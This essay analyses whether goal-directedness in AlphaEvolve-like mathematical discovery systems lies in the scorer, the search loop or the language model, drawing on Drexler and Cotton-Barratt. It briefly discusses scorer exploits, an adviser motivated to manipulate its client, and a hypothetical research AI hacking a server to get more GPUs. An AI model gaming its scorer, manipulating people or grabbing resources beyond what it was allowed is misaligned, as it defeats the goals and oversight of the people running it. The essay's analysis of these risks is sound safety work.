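# Where goal-directedness resides in AI systems that search for new mathematics

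## How a language model and a search program make mathematical discoveries together

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for new mathematical objects, such as tighter packings of shapes or larger sets of numbers with some required property. It combines a large language model, which is a neural network trained on text and code, with an ordinary search program written by people. The model writes computer programs. The search program runs them, scores their output, and picks which ones to include in the model's next prompt. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system and reported, among other results, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of that kind, from 1969, needed 49. When such a system finds a new result, it is unclear what in the system was trying to find it.

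Goal-directedness is hard to attribute to any one part of the system. The language model writes the code, but each request to it covers one change to one program and then ends. The search program raises the score over days but contains no mathematics of its own. The people who set up the run decide what counts as success, but then leave the system to run without them.

Where goal-directedness resides matters in debates about AI risk. According to one influential argument, very capable systems must use consequentialist planning, choosing actions for their predicted effects on the world, and a system that plans towards the wrong goal could do enormous harm. A system that makes discoveries without planning, or whose only goal is a few lines of code that anyone can read, would be a problem for that argument.

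Goal-directedness is the degree to which working towards some outcome explains a system's behaviour, though formal definitions differ. Planning means choosing a step by predicting where it leads and comparing that with a goal. Selection means producing candidates, testing them and keeping the best, which requires no prediction. For example, a gardener who keeps seed from the tallest plants each year gets taller plants by selection, without predicting how any particular seed will grow.

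The scaffold is the ordinary software around a language model that determines when the model runs, what input it receives and how its output is used. The outer loop is the part of the scaffold that repeatedly requests candidates, scores them and selects which to build on. The proposing model is the language model that writes the candidates. The scorer is the code that gives each candidate a number or a pass/fail verdict; papers also call it an evaluator, a verifier or a fitness function.

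### What people supply

To start an AlphaEvolve run, a person supplies a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The problem statement is in plain language and goes into the model's instructions. The initial program is usually a naive solution. The evaluation function is the scorer, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

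For mathematical problems, the scorer is often very short. If the aim is to find a large graph (a network of points and connecting lines) with some property, the scorer runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. By convention, higher scores are better. The initial program can be even shorter, such as a one-line function that returns a constant, as long as it runs. Special comments in the file mark the blocks of code the model may rewrite, and the rest stays as the person wrote it.

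Novikov and colleagues summarize the division of work in a diagram in which the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The commercial version keeps this division. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the company provides the models, the store of programs and the code that writes the prompts, while customers must write the scorer.

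In practice, it takes work to specify what the search should look for. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and found that they rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One participant wanted to complete a task with as few hyperplanes (flat slices through a high-dimensional space) as possible. The search stalled because the score counted only whole hyperplanes, so an arrangement that almost worked with one fewer got no credit for being close. The participant and the development team therefore discussed giving partial credit for near misses, with a heavy penalty for whatever the hyperplanes still missed. The scorer stays fixed during a run, but people revise it between runs based on the previous run's results.

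### One turn of the loop

A run stores everything it produces in a program database, and the outer loop repeats the same few operations thousands of times.

The loop first draws a parent program from the database, along with some others to serve as inspiration. Better-scoring programs are more likely to be chosen, but the loop doesn't simply take the current best. The database borrows from two older methods in evolutionary computing. One, called MAP-elites, keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, and the other splits the population into "islands" that evolve separately. Both preserve variety, so the search doesn't concentrate on an early success that leads to no further improvement.

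Next, the scaffold assembles a prompt containing the parent program, several earlier programs with their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. The person running the experiment can add equations, hints or whole research papers. Optionally, the model writes some of the instructions, which then evolve in a separate database.

The proposing model replies with an edit, which gives passages to find in the parent program and passages to replace them with. Sometimes it gives reasons first. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, where the task is to improve an image classifier, the model first writes that the current network is small and that more capacity and some regularisation should help it on unseen data, and then gives the code changes. The original system divided this work between two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many edits and a stronger one to produce occasional better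 ideas.

Ordinary code then splices the edit into the parent to make a child program, and the scorer runs the child. To save time, the scorer can start with easy tests and move on to harder ones only if the child passes. Scoring may take seconds, or on the order of 100 hours of computing. For qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity, the person can add a separate language model call to the scorer to grade the child.

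Finally, the child goes into the database with its scores and, as Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* specifies, a record of its parents. A child survives only in the sense that a good score gives it a good chance of becoming a parent later. Children with bad scores mostly go unused. The loop repeats until it reaches a preset number of programs or someone stops it. A full run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

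The proposing model does not change during the search, so one call can influence a later one only through text saved in the database and included in the later call's prompt.

One way to measure how much this accumulation matters is to compare the full system with independent sampling, which means asking the model for many candidates from scratch and keeping the highest-scoring one. Novikov and colleagues ran something close to this, a version that gave the model the same initial program every time. They tried it on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both, it did clearly worse than the full system for the same amount of computing, averaged over three runs. At least on these two problems, then, building on earlier candidates gives better results than only filtering the model's guesses.

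### The predecessor

The design comes from FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, describe nearly the same cycle. A person writes a scoring procedure and a seed program. The system then picks programs from a pool, a language model builds on them, and the best new ones go back into the pool. FunSearch is best known for finding larger cap sets, in some settings, than anyone had before. A cap set is a set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line.

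AlphaEvolve differs from the earlier FunSearch mostly in how much each call to the language model contributes. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, used millions of samples from a small model, and gained nothing from a larger one. AlphaEvolve edits files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and improves as the model improves. One could fairly describe the model in FunSearch as a source of plausible variations for the search loop to select from, but that description fits AlphaEvolve less well.

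How much a stronger model helps depends on the problem. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compared a strong model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less. On a fairly easy inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still the least expensive way to beat the published record, at a total of a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Newer systems let teams of agents run the search, with many instances of a model working on one problem at once, using tools and exchanging messages.

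### Five circles in a square

A toy version of a problem that AlphaEvolve has worked on illustrates the loop and is small enough to check by hand. The task is to place at most five non-overlapping circles inside a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

The scorer runs a candidate program, which returns a list of centres and radii. It checks that every circle lies inside the square and that the centres of any two circles are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. If both checks pass, the scorer returns the sum of all the radii. Otherwise, it rejects the candidate.

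Suppose the initial program places four circles of radius 0.25, one in each corner, so that they just touch. Its score is 1.0. The outer loop puts this program and its score into a prompt, and the proposing model returns three different edits over the next few turns.

- The first adds a fifth circle in the central gap. The middle of the square is 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.3536 from the centre of each corner circle, and the corner circle takes up 0.25 of that, which leaves 0.1036. A fifth circle of that radius brings the score to 1.1036. This child survives and is the new best.
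- The second gives the central circle a radius of 0.12. The radii now add up to 1.12, which would be better, but 0.12 + 0.25 is more than 0.3536. The circles overlap and the scorer rejects the child.
- The third shrinks the corner circles to 0.24 to make room for a central one of 0.1277. That is allowed and scores 1.0877, which beats the initial program and loses to the first child. The database may keep it anyway, for variety.

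The third child is a dead end. If the corner circles have radius *r*, the central one can have radius √2(0.5 − *r*) − *r*, so the sum of the five radii is about 0.707 + 1.586*r*. This sum grows with *r* until the corner circles touch at *r* = 0.25, where it reaches 1.1036. That matches the best known sum for five circles, which Specht (2026) lists as 1.103553. The loop contains neither this algebra nor Specht's table, so it would keep producing children until it reached its limit.

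Each part works with only a fraction of the information in the run:

| Part | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The problem and the rules for a valid packing | The best arrangement |
| The scorer | Those rules, and the one candidate it is running | Earlier candidates, and any means of improving this one |
| The program database | Every program so far, with scores and parents | Any representation of circles or squares as such |
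| The proposing model | The prompt, and whatever geometry it absorbed in training | Most of the run's history, and the scorer's verdict on its edit |
| The child program | Its own instructions | Any view of the other programs |

If the model calculates the value 0.1036 before writing the edit, it has predicted the result of its step. It may instead put in 0.12 because that looks about right, without predicting the result. That edit is rejected, but a later call to the model may put in 0.10, and another may improve on that. The loop can end up at much the same packing either way, so we can't tell from the finished packing how much prediction went into it.

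The whole method also depends on the scorer being correct. Without the overlap check, a program could stack five circles of radius 0.5 on top of each other and score 2.5. That would be a scorer exploit, a candidate that scores well without doing what the people who wrote the scorer wanted.

Real scorers tend to penalize failures less harshly than this one. When Georgiev and colleagues packed polygons, they penalized overlapping arrangements in proportion to the overlap, because a near miss can be a useful starting point. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, they replaced a count of touching cylinders with a score based on distances, and the search went faster and got further.

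### What the evolved programs do

The programs in the circle example output their answer directly. Georgiev and colleagues justify evolving programs, rather than adjusting the circles themselves, on the grounds that many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck often don't. A search through short programs therefore tends to find structured, symmetric objects. It also examines far fewer candidates, which matters when each one requires a call to a language model.

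That last point becomes a weakness when scoring is fast, because a conventional search can try millions of candidates in the time the model takes to write one program. Search mode addresses this by making each evolved program itself a search, so that one slow call to the model leads to a huge number of quick computations. The scorer gives the program a fixed time, for instance 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. For example, a program might start from five equal circles of radius 0.207, whose radii total about 1.036, then adjust centres and radii at random and keep every change that raises the total.

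Each program receives the best construction so far and has to improve on it, so the population comes to consist of "improvers". Early in a run the loop favours programs that make large, exploratory changes, and later it favours ones that make small refinements. Several programs in succession often contribute to the final object, and they can be very hard to interpret. In search mode, the evolved program is also a candidate for what pursues the goal, because it works towards a higher score for its 100 seconds, in whatever sense a hill-climbing routine can.

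In generalizer mode, the harder task is to find a single program that gives a good construction for every size *n*. The scorer runs the program on many values of *n* and averages the results, which penalises tricks that work at only one size. A rule that looks natural at small sizes can be beaten at slightly larger ones. For example, filling the square with a regular grid of equal circles scores 1.0 for four circles and 1.5 for nine, but Specht lists 1.524 for nine.

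This mode succeeded on the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set of points, in a grid that wraps around with a prime number *p* of points on each side, that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime *p* that is one more than a multiple of four, which slightly refined the previous bound. The scorer had tested only finitely many primes, so the general result needed a proof. Two other Google systems supplied it. Deep Think wrote the proof, and AlphaProof turned it into a form that a computer could check.

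Averages over finitely many sizes can also mislead. In another problem, AlphaEvolve's constructions seemed to beat a known exponent for primes around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would vanish as the sets grew.

Sometimes generalizer mode involves hardly any search. On a problem about stacking blocks so that they extend over an edge, AlphaEvolve had the right form of the solution after one or two turns of the loop. Before writing its code, the proposing model wrote out a derivation that reduced the constraints to a recurrence. On the next turn, it replaced the recurrence with a formula in harmonic numbers (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on). Selection probably contributed little to this result, though it clearly contributes a great deal in a long run in search mode.

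### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues published the broadest test so far in November 2025. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some solved and some open, and reported on all of them, including those they had tried only briefly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve made small improvements on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the rest.

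Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have got any one of the results in a few months. The team got comparable results in a day or two, though they were not experts in many of these areas.

Many of the gains are numerically small. In the real version of the circle problem, with 26 circles, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635. Other researchers then improved that packing in the later decimal places, and a brief further run of AlphaEvolve beat their result. Georgiev and colleagues remark that this kind of progress depends largely on how much computing one uses. The records also do not always last. AlphaEvolve raised one bound on sums and differences of sets of integers from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians soon raised it to 1.1731 with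 methods closer to the older ones.

AlphaEvolve does well when a score rises smoothly towards good solutions, and when the answer is a clever combination of standard ideas that nobody has had time to find. On an 80-year-old problem about hypergraphs, it typically reproduced the best known construction in a single step and then found nothing better. Georgiev and colleagues think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has nevertheless continued to produce results, helping to solve some of Paul Erdős's problems and improving lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable.

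Human advice made a large difference throughout. In one task, AlphaEvolve had to build a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any spacing d, the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. Without guidance, it reached length 200 before it slowed down. When it was advised to try sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so, it reached 380 in the same time, still far from the known maximum of 1,160.

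Another hint gave an achievable result but no method. The task was to find small Nikodym sets, in which every point of a finite plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane with *q*² points, AlphaEvolve's first constructions left out only about *q* log *q* points. The mathematicians then reran the experiment, adding to the prompt only the fact that leaving out roughly *q*^(3/2) points was possible. The new run immediately began finding sets that left out a fixed fraction of that much larger number, and it eventually reached the full number.

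## The view that the goal belongs to the scaffold

On the simplest account of AlphaEvolve, the goal lies in the scorer, and ultimately in the people who wrote the scorer, while the proposing model only supplies suggestions.

The best argument for this account comes from changing only one part of the system. Suppose someone rewrites the scorer in the toy problem of packing circles into a square, so that it requires exactly five circles and returns the radius of the smallest one instead of the sum of the radii. The packing that won before now scores 0.1036, the radius of its central circle. The packing with slightly smaller corner circles, which used to score lower, has a larger central circle and now scores 0.1277. Shrinking the corner circles further keeps raising the score until all five circles have a radius of about 0.207. The small change to the scorer leads the search to a different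 packing, even though the same language model makes the suggestions.

When Georgiev and colleagues switched between a strong model and a cheap one, the speed of the search changed but its goal stayed the same. They also found that runs using only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. They suspect that the cheaper model helps by adding variety, which makes sense if the model's role is to produce a wide range of candidates for the scorer to select from.

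The commercial version of AlphaEvolve keeps the model out of scoring as far as possible. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises customers to calculate scores with ordinary deterministic code rather than a language model, because AlphaEvolve searches for whatever scores highly. AlphaEvolve ignores any program without a score. Customers can record why a program failed for their own reference, but the search doesn't use that information.

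### Agency in four parts

*Decomposing Agency*, an essay by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (published as owencb, 2024), makes the same case more carefully. Cotton-Barratt argues that an agent that is a single unit, like a person, is only a special case, although people tend to imagine AI agents this way. An effective agent needs four parts, which different systems can provide, connected by some kind of scaffolding. The table below gives the essay's example of making tea and then applies the four parts to AlphaEvolve.

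| Part of agency | Making tea | In AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Goals: what the agent is trying to achieve | Wanting a cup of tea | The scorer and the problem statement |
| Implementation capacity: the ability to act | Hands and legs | The code that applies edits, and the computers that run the programs |
| Situational awareness: understanding of the relevant world | Knowing where the kettle is | The program database, the prompt, and the mathematics the model learned in training |
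| Planning capacity: the ability to choose actions that further the goal | Deciding to go downstairs and put the kettle on | Mostly the proposing model, with the outer loop choosing which program to build on |

Under this division, the model can help to reach a goal without having one. Cotton-Barratt thinks a system could provide useful plans towards a user's goals while having none of its own in any meaningful sense, and that another could have goals with no real ability to plan. A publicly traded company, for example, has the goal of maximizing shareholder value as a legal entity, but it can't think, so its board of directors plans for it. On the scaffold view, the scorer is like the company and the proposing model is like the board.

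A goal doesn't have to be a written instruction either. The essay suggests, as one option, training a classifier to approve of certain outcomes and then telling a planner to aim for outcomes it would approve. AlphaEvolve's scorer is similar, except that it is usually a short program that a person can read.

Situational awareness is harder to assign to one part of the system. People control much of what the model learns about a run. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a program that worked for every size *n*, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small *n*, and found that this restriction helped it generalize. But the model's knowledge of mathematics comes from training, and the scaffold can't remove it or transfer it to another component.

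A reader commented on *Decomposing agency* that some kinds of awareness suit some goals better than others, so parts that developed together will probably work better than parts that someone has mixed and matched. A year after the essay came out, one of its authors commented that it raises many more questions than it answers and is most useful for avoiding confused assumptions. Its framework is a good way to describe AlphaEvolve, but it wasn't meant to settle what has a goal.

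### AI as a set of services

The idea that powerful AI could consist of parts with no overall agent is older than AlphaEvolve. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI was developing towards "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform tasks, including building new services, and in which agents are one kind of product among many. According to *AI Services CAIS*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, an AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. These limits don't apply to an agent with open-ended goals.

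Drexler used engineering design as a test case, since it seems to call for exactly the kind of planning that people worry about. The proposed design service has these parts:

- An interface discusses with people what they want to build.
- A second layer turns the informal description into a formal specification, which people can refine.
- The core generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, over and over.
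- A shared library stores designs so that later work can build on them.

This closely resembles AlphaEvolve, which appeared six years later. The core corresponds to the outer loop and the library to the program database. Drexler points out that no component has the task of improving its own structure or of maximizing a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible state of the world. The service can therefore produce excellent designs without containing anything that wants the world to be a certain way.

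Drexler also has a reason to expect that the parts won't develop other aims. Anything a component does besides its task uses time and computing power, so developers who select for performance will tend to remove it. This argument is weaker for AlphaEvolve's proposing model than for the programs it writes, because the loop selects among programs during a run but doesn't change the model. If selection has removed stray aims from the model, it did so earlier, in training, without the scorer.

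Drexler makes a separate argument about advice. An adviser that aims to bring about a result has a reason to manipulate the client, because advice has no effect unless someone follows it. Let *P*(*a*) be the chance that the client follows advice *a*, *V* the value of the outcome, and E[*V* | *a*] its expected value if the client follows *a*. If ignored advice is worth nothing, this adviser does best by maximizing *P*(*a*) × E[*V* | *a*]. A safer adviser maximizes only E[*V* | *a*], so it gains nothing by being persuasive. AlphaEvolve's scorer rewards the safer kind of advice. The model may give reasons for an edit, but the score depends on how the edited program performs, unless someone has added a language model to the scorer as a judge.

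Drexler's services picture has held up better than many forecasts from 2019. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people's first contact with powerful AI would be with a set of interacting services rather than an inscrutable independent agent. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of Drexler's thinking. The scaffold view of AlphaEvolve depends on the same rejection. We would assume that a person who produced these results wanted to find them, but we need an argument to assume the same of a system built from separate parts.

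### Who sets the goal

Bäuerle and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on where AlphaEvolve's goals come from. They spent nine months developing an interface for the system with experts inside the company, including theoretical mathematicians and machine learning researchers. These experts worked for many months to find constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A request that makes mathematical sense can still be a poor search target. For kissing numbers, for example, they got better results with a time-limited search, much like search mode, than by asking for the best set of points directly.

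The 11 mathematicians in the team's three-month study came from outside the company. All were faculty or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, ranging from theorists who rarely write code to people proficient in Python. Each had a 45-minute introduction and could then use AlphaEvolve freely on their own research problems. After three or four weeks, the researchers interviewed the participants for 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers also collected messages from a channel shared by participants and developers, along with the settings and results of every experiment. Two researchers separately searched the interviews and messages for recurring themes, then compared their findings.

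Bäuerle and colleagues' main finding is that the participants arrived with unfinished goals and worked them out by running experiments, looking at the results and changing the specification. The researchers call this process "intentmaking". One participant, working on a problem about the connectivity of matrices, started and stopped a series of short runs before committing to runs of several days.

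Every revision came from a person and took effect through the specification, which supports the scaffold view. But the interface that the participants used complicates the claim that people write the scorer. In it, a language model drafts the scorer, the initial program and the problem statement from a short description, and a second model checks the draft for known loopholes. One participant deliberately spent little time deciding what to ask for, reasoning that it would be easier to see the assistant's guess and correct it. The person can still test, edit or reject any of the draft, so people have the final say over the goal, but a model often writes the first version.

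The participants also cared about things that a scorer measuring only the size of a graph leaves out. Some let a run continue after it had found a good solution, to see whether it would find a simpler one. Others wanted to know whether a high score came from a lucky configuration or from a new idea that they could use elsewhere. The outer loop selects only for the goal in the code, which is a small part of what the mathematicians were trying to do.

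In this study, the researchers evaluated an interface they had built themselves, the participants had help from the development team and few limits on computing, and there was no comparison group. Because the team kept records of each experiment, the study is good evidence about who revises the goal, but it can't show how much of the mathematical success came from those revisions.

Georgiev and colleagues make a stronger claim about human influence, reporting that in their experience AlphaEvolve has always done much better when the user is an expert on the problem. They give no figures or controlled comparison, so this is best taken as the judgement of people who had used the system a great deal. Part of an expert's skill is designing the scorer, because a careless one can draw the search towards stable, trivial solutions. Much of the rest goes into the advice in the prompt. Georgiev and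 colleagues write that AlphaEvolve tries to "squeeze the most out of the advice" while keeping to the gist of it.

The Nikodym experiment shows why prompts are awkward evidence for the scaffold view. In a plane of *q*² points, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only about *q* log *q* points until the mathematicians told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible. Here *q* was the square of a prime, and for such *q* no Nikodym set can leave out more than that, apart from smaller terms.

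For example, if *q* = 101² = 10,201, the plane has about 104 million points. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, the unaided sets leave out about 94,000 points and the later sets about 1.03 million, so they contain 99.91% and 99.01% of the plane respectively. A scorer that measures size would rank the later set higher once somebody produced it, but it doesn't indicate that such a set exists or that a search stuck at 99.91% has stopped far too early.

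People supplied that missing information through the hint, but they gave it to the model as a sentence of mathematics and, as far as the account goes, did not change the scorer. A search that altered programs at random would have gained nothing from that sentence. Either the model worked out how to reach the target or, since constructions of this size were already in the literature, the hint led it to recall something from its training. In both cases, the experiment shows how much people steer the search and that the model does more than provide variety.

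### Storing a goal and pursuing one

A weakness of the argument from changing one part of the system is that it applies equally well to people. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, an employee builds a website to a design brief. A different brief would lead to a different website, but nobody concludes that the brief was pursuing the website while the employee only made suggestions. The employee pursues the criterion of success stored in the brief. A scorer on its own is no more active than a brief, since it only receives a packing and returns a number.

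A defender of the scaffold view can answer that the goal belongs to the outer loop as well as the scorer. An employee remembers the brief and works towards it for weeks. AlphaEvolve's model doesn't, because each call ends after one edit and the next starts from a new prompt. Ordinary code holds the search to a single criterion for days, through thousands of edits. I think this persistence is the strongest point in favour of the view, even if the ideas come from outside the scaffold.

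It is less clear that this code can "have" a goal, because it represents almost nothing about the world. The circle scorer contains no information about why anyone would want to pack circles. It also doesn't intend anything, whereas for Cotton-Barratt, a goal is something an agent acts to achieve, and what matters is that the agent intends the world to be different from how it is.

The best reply is that a component can supply a goal without understanding it. The essay mentions the executors of wills, who plan and act toward a goal set by somebody else's wishes. Although a will is a piece of paper, it determines what the executor should bring about, and the wishes in it belong to the person who wrote it. In the same way, the scorer can have a goal on behalf of the people who wrote it.

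This reply seems right to me, but it raises a problem. If the goal belongs to the people, then the scorer is only a record of it, and records can contain mistakes. An executor who notices an obvious slip in a will can ask what the writer meant, but the outer loop follows the code as written, so exploits of the scorer survive. When the code doesn't match what the people intended, anyone who says that the goal belongs to "the scorer, and behind it the people" has to choose which of the two it belongs to.

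The other difficulty is that the four-part division gives the model a larger role than the scaffold view allows. Cotton-Barratt describes a source of planning capacity as something that takes in a goal and a description of a situation and returns a somewhat effective action. A call to the proposing model fits this description almost exactly, since the model takes in the problem statement and some scored programs and returns an edit. The definition is loose enough to include a model that produces good edits out of habit, without predicting their results. Still, if we use this division to place the goal in the scaffold, we must also place most of the planning capacity in the model.

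An AI system might be able to plan without having goals of its own. People can work out how to break into a house without wanting to, and Cotton-Barratt sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't be similar. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that, in practice, it may be hard to build a strong general-purpose planner without accidentally building in some goal-directedness.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares put this objection to Drexler's services more bluntly. He argued that if you split a system into separate services, either none of them contains the heart of intelligence and the system is too weak to matter, or one of them does and the whole problem of controlling a dangerous agent remains within that service. AlphaEvolve has moved some way towards the second case. Unlike FunSearch, it improves as its language model does, so more of its ability is in that model.

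Drexler's later work accepts part of this. In an essay on "open agencies", where models propose plans in response to prompts and other systems help people choose among them, Drexler says that the division is between roles, any of which could be filled by arbitrarily capable models. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, which revisits the 2019 report after the arrival of large language models, Drexler (2023) writes that intelligence has turned out to be possible without goals, but that the same models can readily play the part of a system with goals, depending on the prompt. General agents may also be easier to build than the report assumed.

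The roles can still make a system safer, because a model that can only propose edits to a program has few ways to act on any aims it might have. But we can't infer from its role that the model has no aims. The AlphaEvolve experiments described so far varied the scorer, the prompt and the model, and none tested whether the proposing model has goals of its own.

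## The view that the agency belongs to the model

If most of AlphaEvolve's planning capacity is in its language model, its agency may be there too. On this view, the scorer specifies the goal and the model pursues it. The model can already find good constructions some of the time, and the scaffold only draws them out by prompting the model repeatedly and keeping the best answer.

Two kinds of evidence support the view that the agency belongs to the model. Better models produce better results, and in several recent experiments, performance fell only slightly when researchers removed the part of the system that builds on earlier candidates.

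### What a better model changes

Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and gets better results with better models. But even FunSearch did worse without a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested this in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, using admissible sets, from which mathematicians derive bounds for cap sets. They searched for a full set of 3,003 elements, running FunSearch five times each with Codey, a Google model for writing code; StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters; and random changes to the code instead of a model.

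Codey found the full set in two runs. StarCoder never did, although its sets were large enough to beat the previous best bound. The random changes stalled at least 240 elements short, even after more than 50 million programs. They also took a lot of work to set up, because the researchers had to list the allowed operations by hand and kept finding gaps, even with FunSearch's best programs as a guide. Still, the random changes did better than the researchers expected, which they took as a sign of how much the rest of the system contributes.

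The loop was essential in FunSearch. When the researchers generated programs from the initial prompt alone, none of five runs found the full set. The only other change that hurt the results as much was removing the skeleton, the human-written code around the one function that FunSearch could rewrite.

In AlphaEvolve, the choice of model matters more, especially on hard problems. Georgiev and colleagues report that the difference in the number of calls needed by a cheap model and an expensive one tends to grow as problems get harder. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small model.

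However, we can't credit the model with the whole improvement over FunSearch. AlphaEvolve also puts more context into its prompts and edits whole files, and removing either feature made it worse at matrix multiplication too.

AlphaEvolve's work on Kakeya sets in four dimensions is better evidence that the scaffold draws out what the model already has. Outside a three-dimensional part of the space, its construction matched one from the literature, up to trivial changes of variable. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that construction. Either the model learned the construction in training or it worked out something very similar. In both cases the number theory came from the model, since the scaffold contains none.

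### Pursuing whichever goal the prompt supplies

AlphaEvolve's model can pack circles in one run and build Kakeya sets in the next, so it has no lasting commitment to either. It could still be goal-directed in a weaker sense. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue about whether capable AI must have goals, separates two meanings of the term:

- The system has a fixed goal that it works towards capably in every context.
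- The system can work towards goals capably, but the context determines which goal it pursues, if any.

One participant, Matt, argues that high capability requires only context-dependent goals, and that a fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous. If AlphaEvolve's model is an agent, its goals are context-dependent. Each prompt supplies a goal, the model proposes an edit that serves it, and the call ends.

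This weakens the main argument for the scaffold view. If we rewrite the scorer and the problem statement, the search moves toward a different packing, but we would expect the same from an agent that adopts whatever goal is in its prompt.

Matt treats breadth of knowledge and breadth of planning as separate properties. His main example is an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning project. It would have to set objectives, break them into smaller ones, test ideas and revise its plans. It might also know how to hack into a server to get more GPUs, the chips that run AI models, without planning to do so, because it plans only with the ordinary methods of research. Similarly, a system might look ahead when it plays chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect.

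The other participant thinks that context-dependent goals are unstable in very capable systems. Research constantly involves noticing that something is missing and finding a way to get it. A system that had learned to do this in thousands of different situations would probably also do it when the missing thing was computing power. A search for spare GPUs is closer to the system's training than some parts of any really novel project. Such a system might also correct its own habits. If training had given it a preference for one style of research, it could notice after six months that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, and practise having them.

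Matt replies that learned abilities can have arbitrary gaps. For example, a language model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to identify her son when given her name. The two do not settle whether a system that behaves like a competent planner must contain a general planning algorithm, or whether enough memorized habits could combine to produce the same behaviour. They also published the dialogue before properly discussing whether such goals survive reflection.

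The instability argument barely applies to AlphaEvolve, because no single call lasts long enough for the model to notice a habit over six months and correct it. The model's goals are therefore fairly unlikely to drift during a run, but only because the scaffold keeps each call short and separate.

### Taking away the loop

If the scaffold only draws out the model's abilities, a much simpler scaffold should draw out nearly as much. Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), using nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they compared two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system.

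One method was independent sampling. The other, sequential sampling, generates programs in batches. Before each new batch, it shows the model a random selection of the earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those with better scores. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, a prompt with little expert advice, and a budget of $20 per problem.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Five of the problems are below. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

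| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
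| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve's results are only for reference, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger, and it had more expert advice.

These counts make the simple methods look slightly better than they are. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on the kissing number, but all three methods fell far short of the earlier record of 592. Because of the cost, Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and its results vary between runs. In a separate test on circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

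A budget of $20 is also small, so the loop might have helped with a larger one. Gideoni and colleagues think their results probably hold at much larger budgets. They cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

The results of sequential sampling are the hardest for the scaffold view to explain. The method uses scores only once, to pick the best-scoring program at the end. Until then, all that matters about a program is whether it ran, so only the model's own attempts to improve on what it sees direct the search towards a higher score.

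Seeing earlier programs mattered more outside mathematics. Sequential sampling matched or beat a system built for machine learning competitions in six of ten such competitions, while independent sampling did so in only two.

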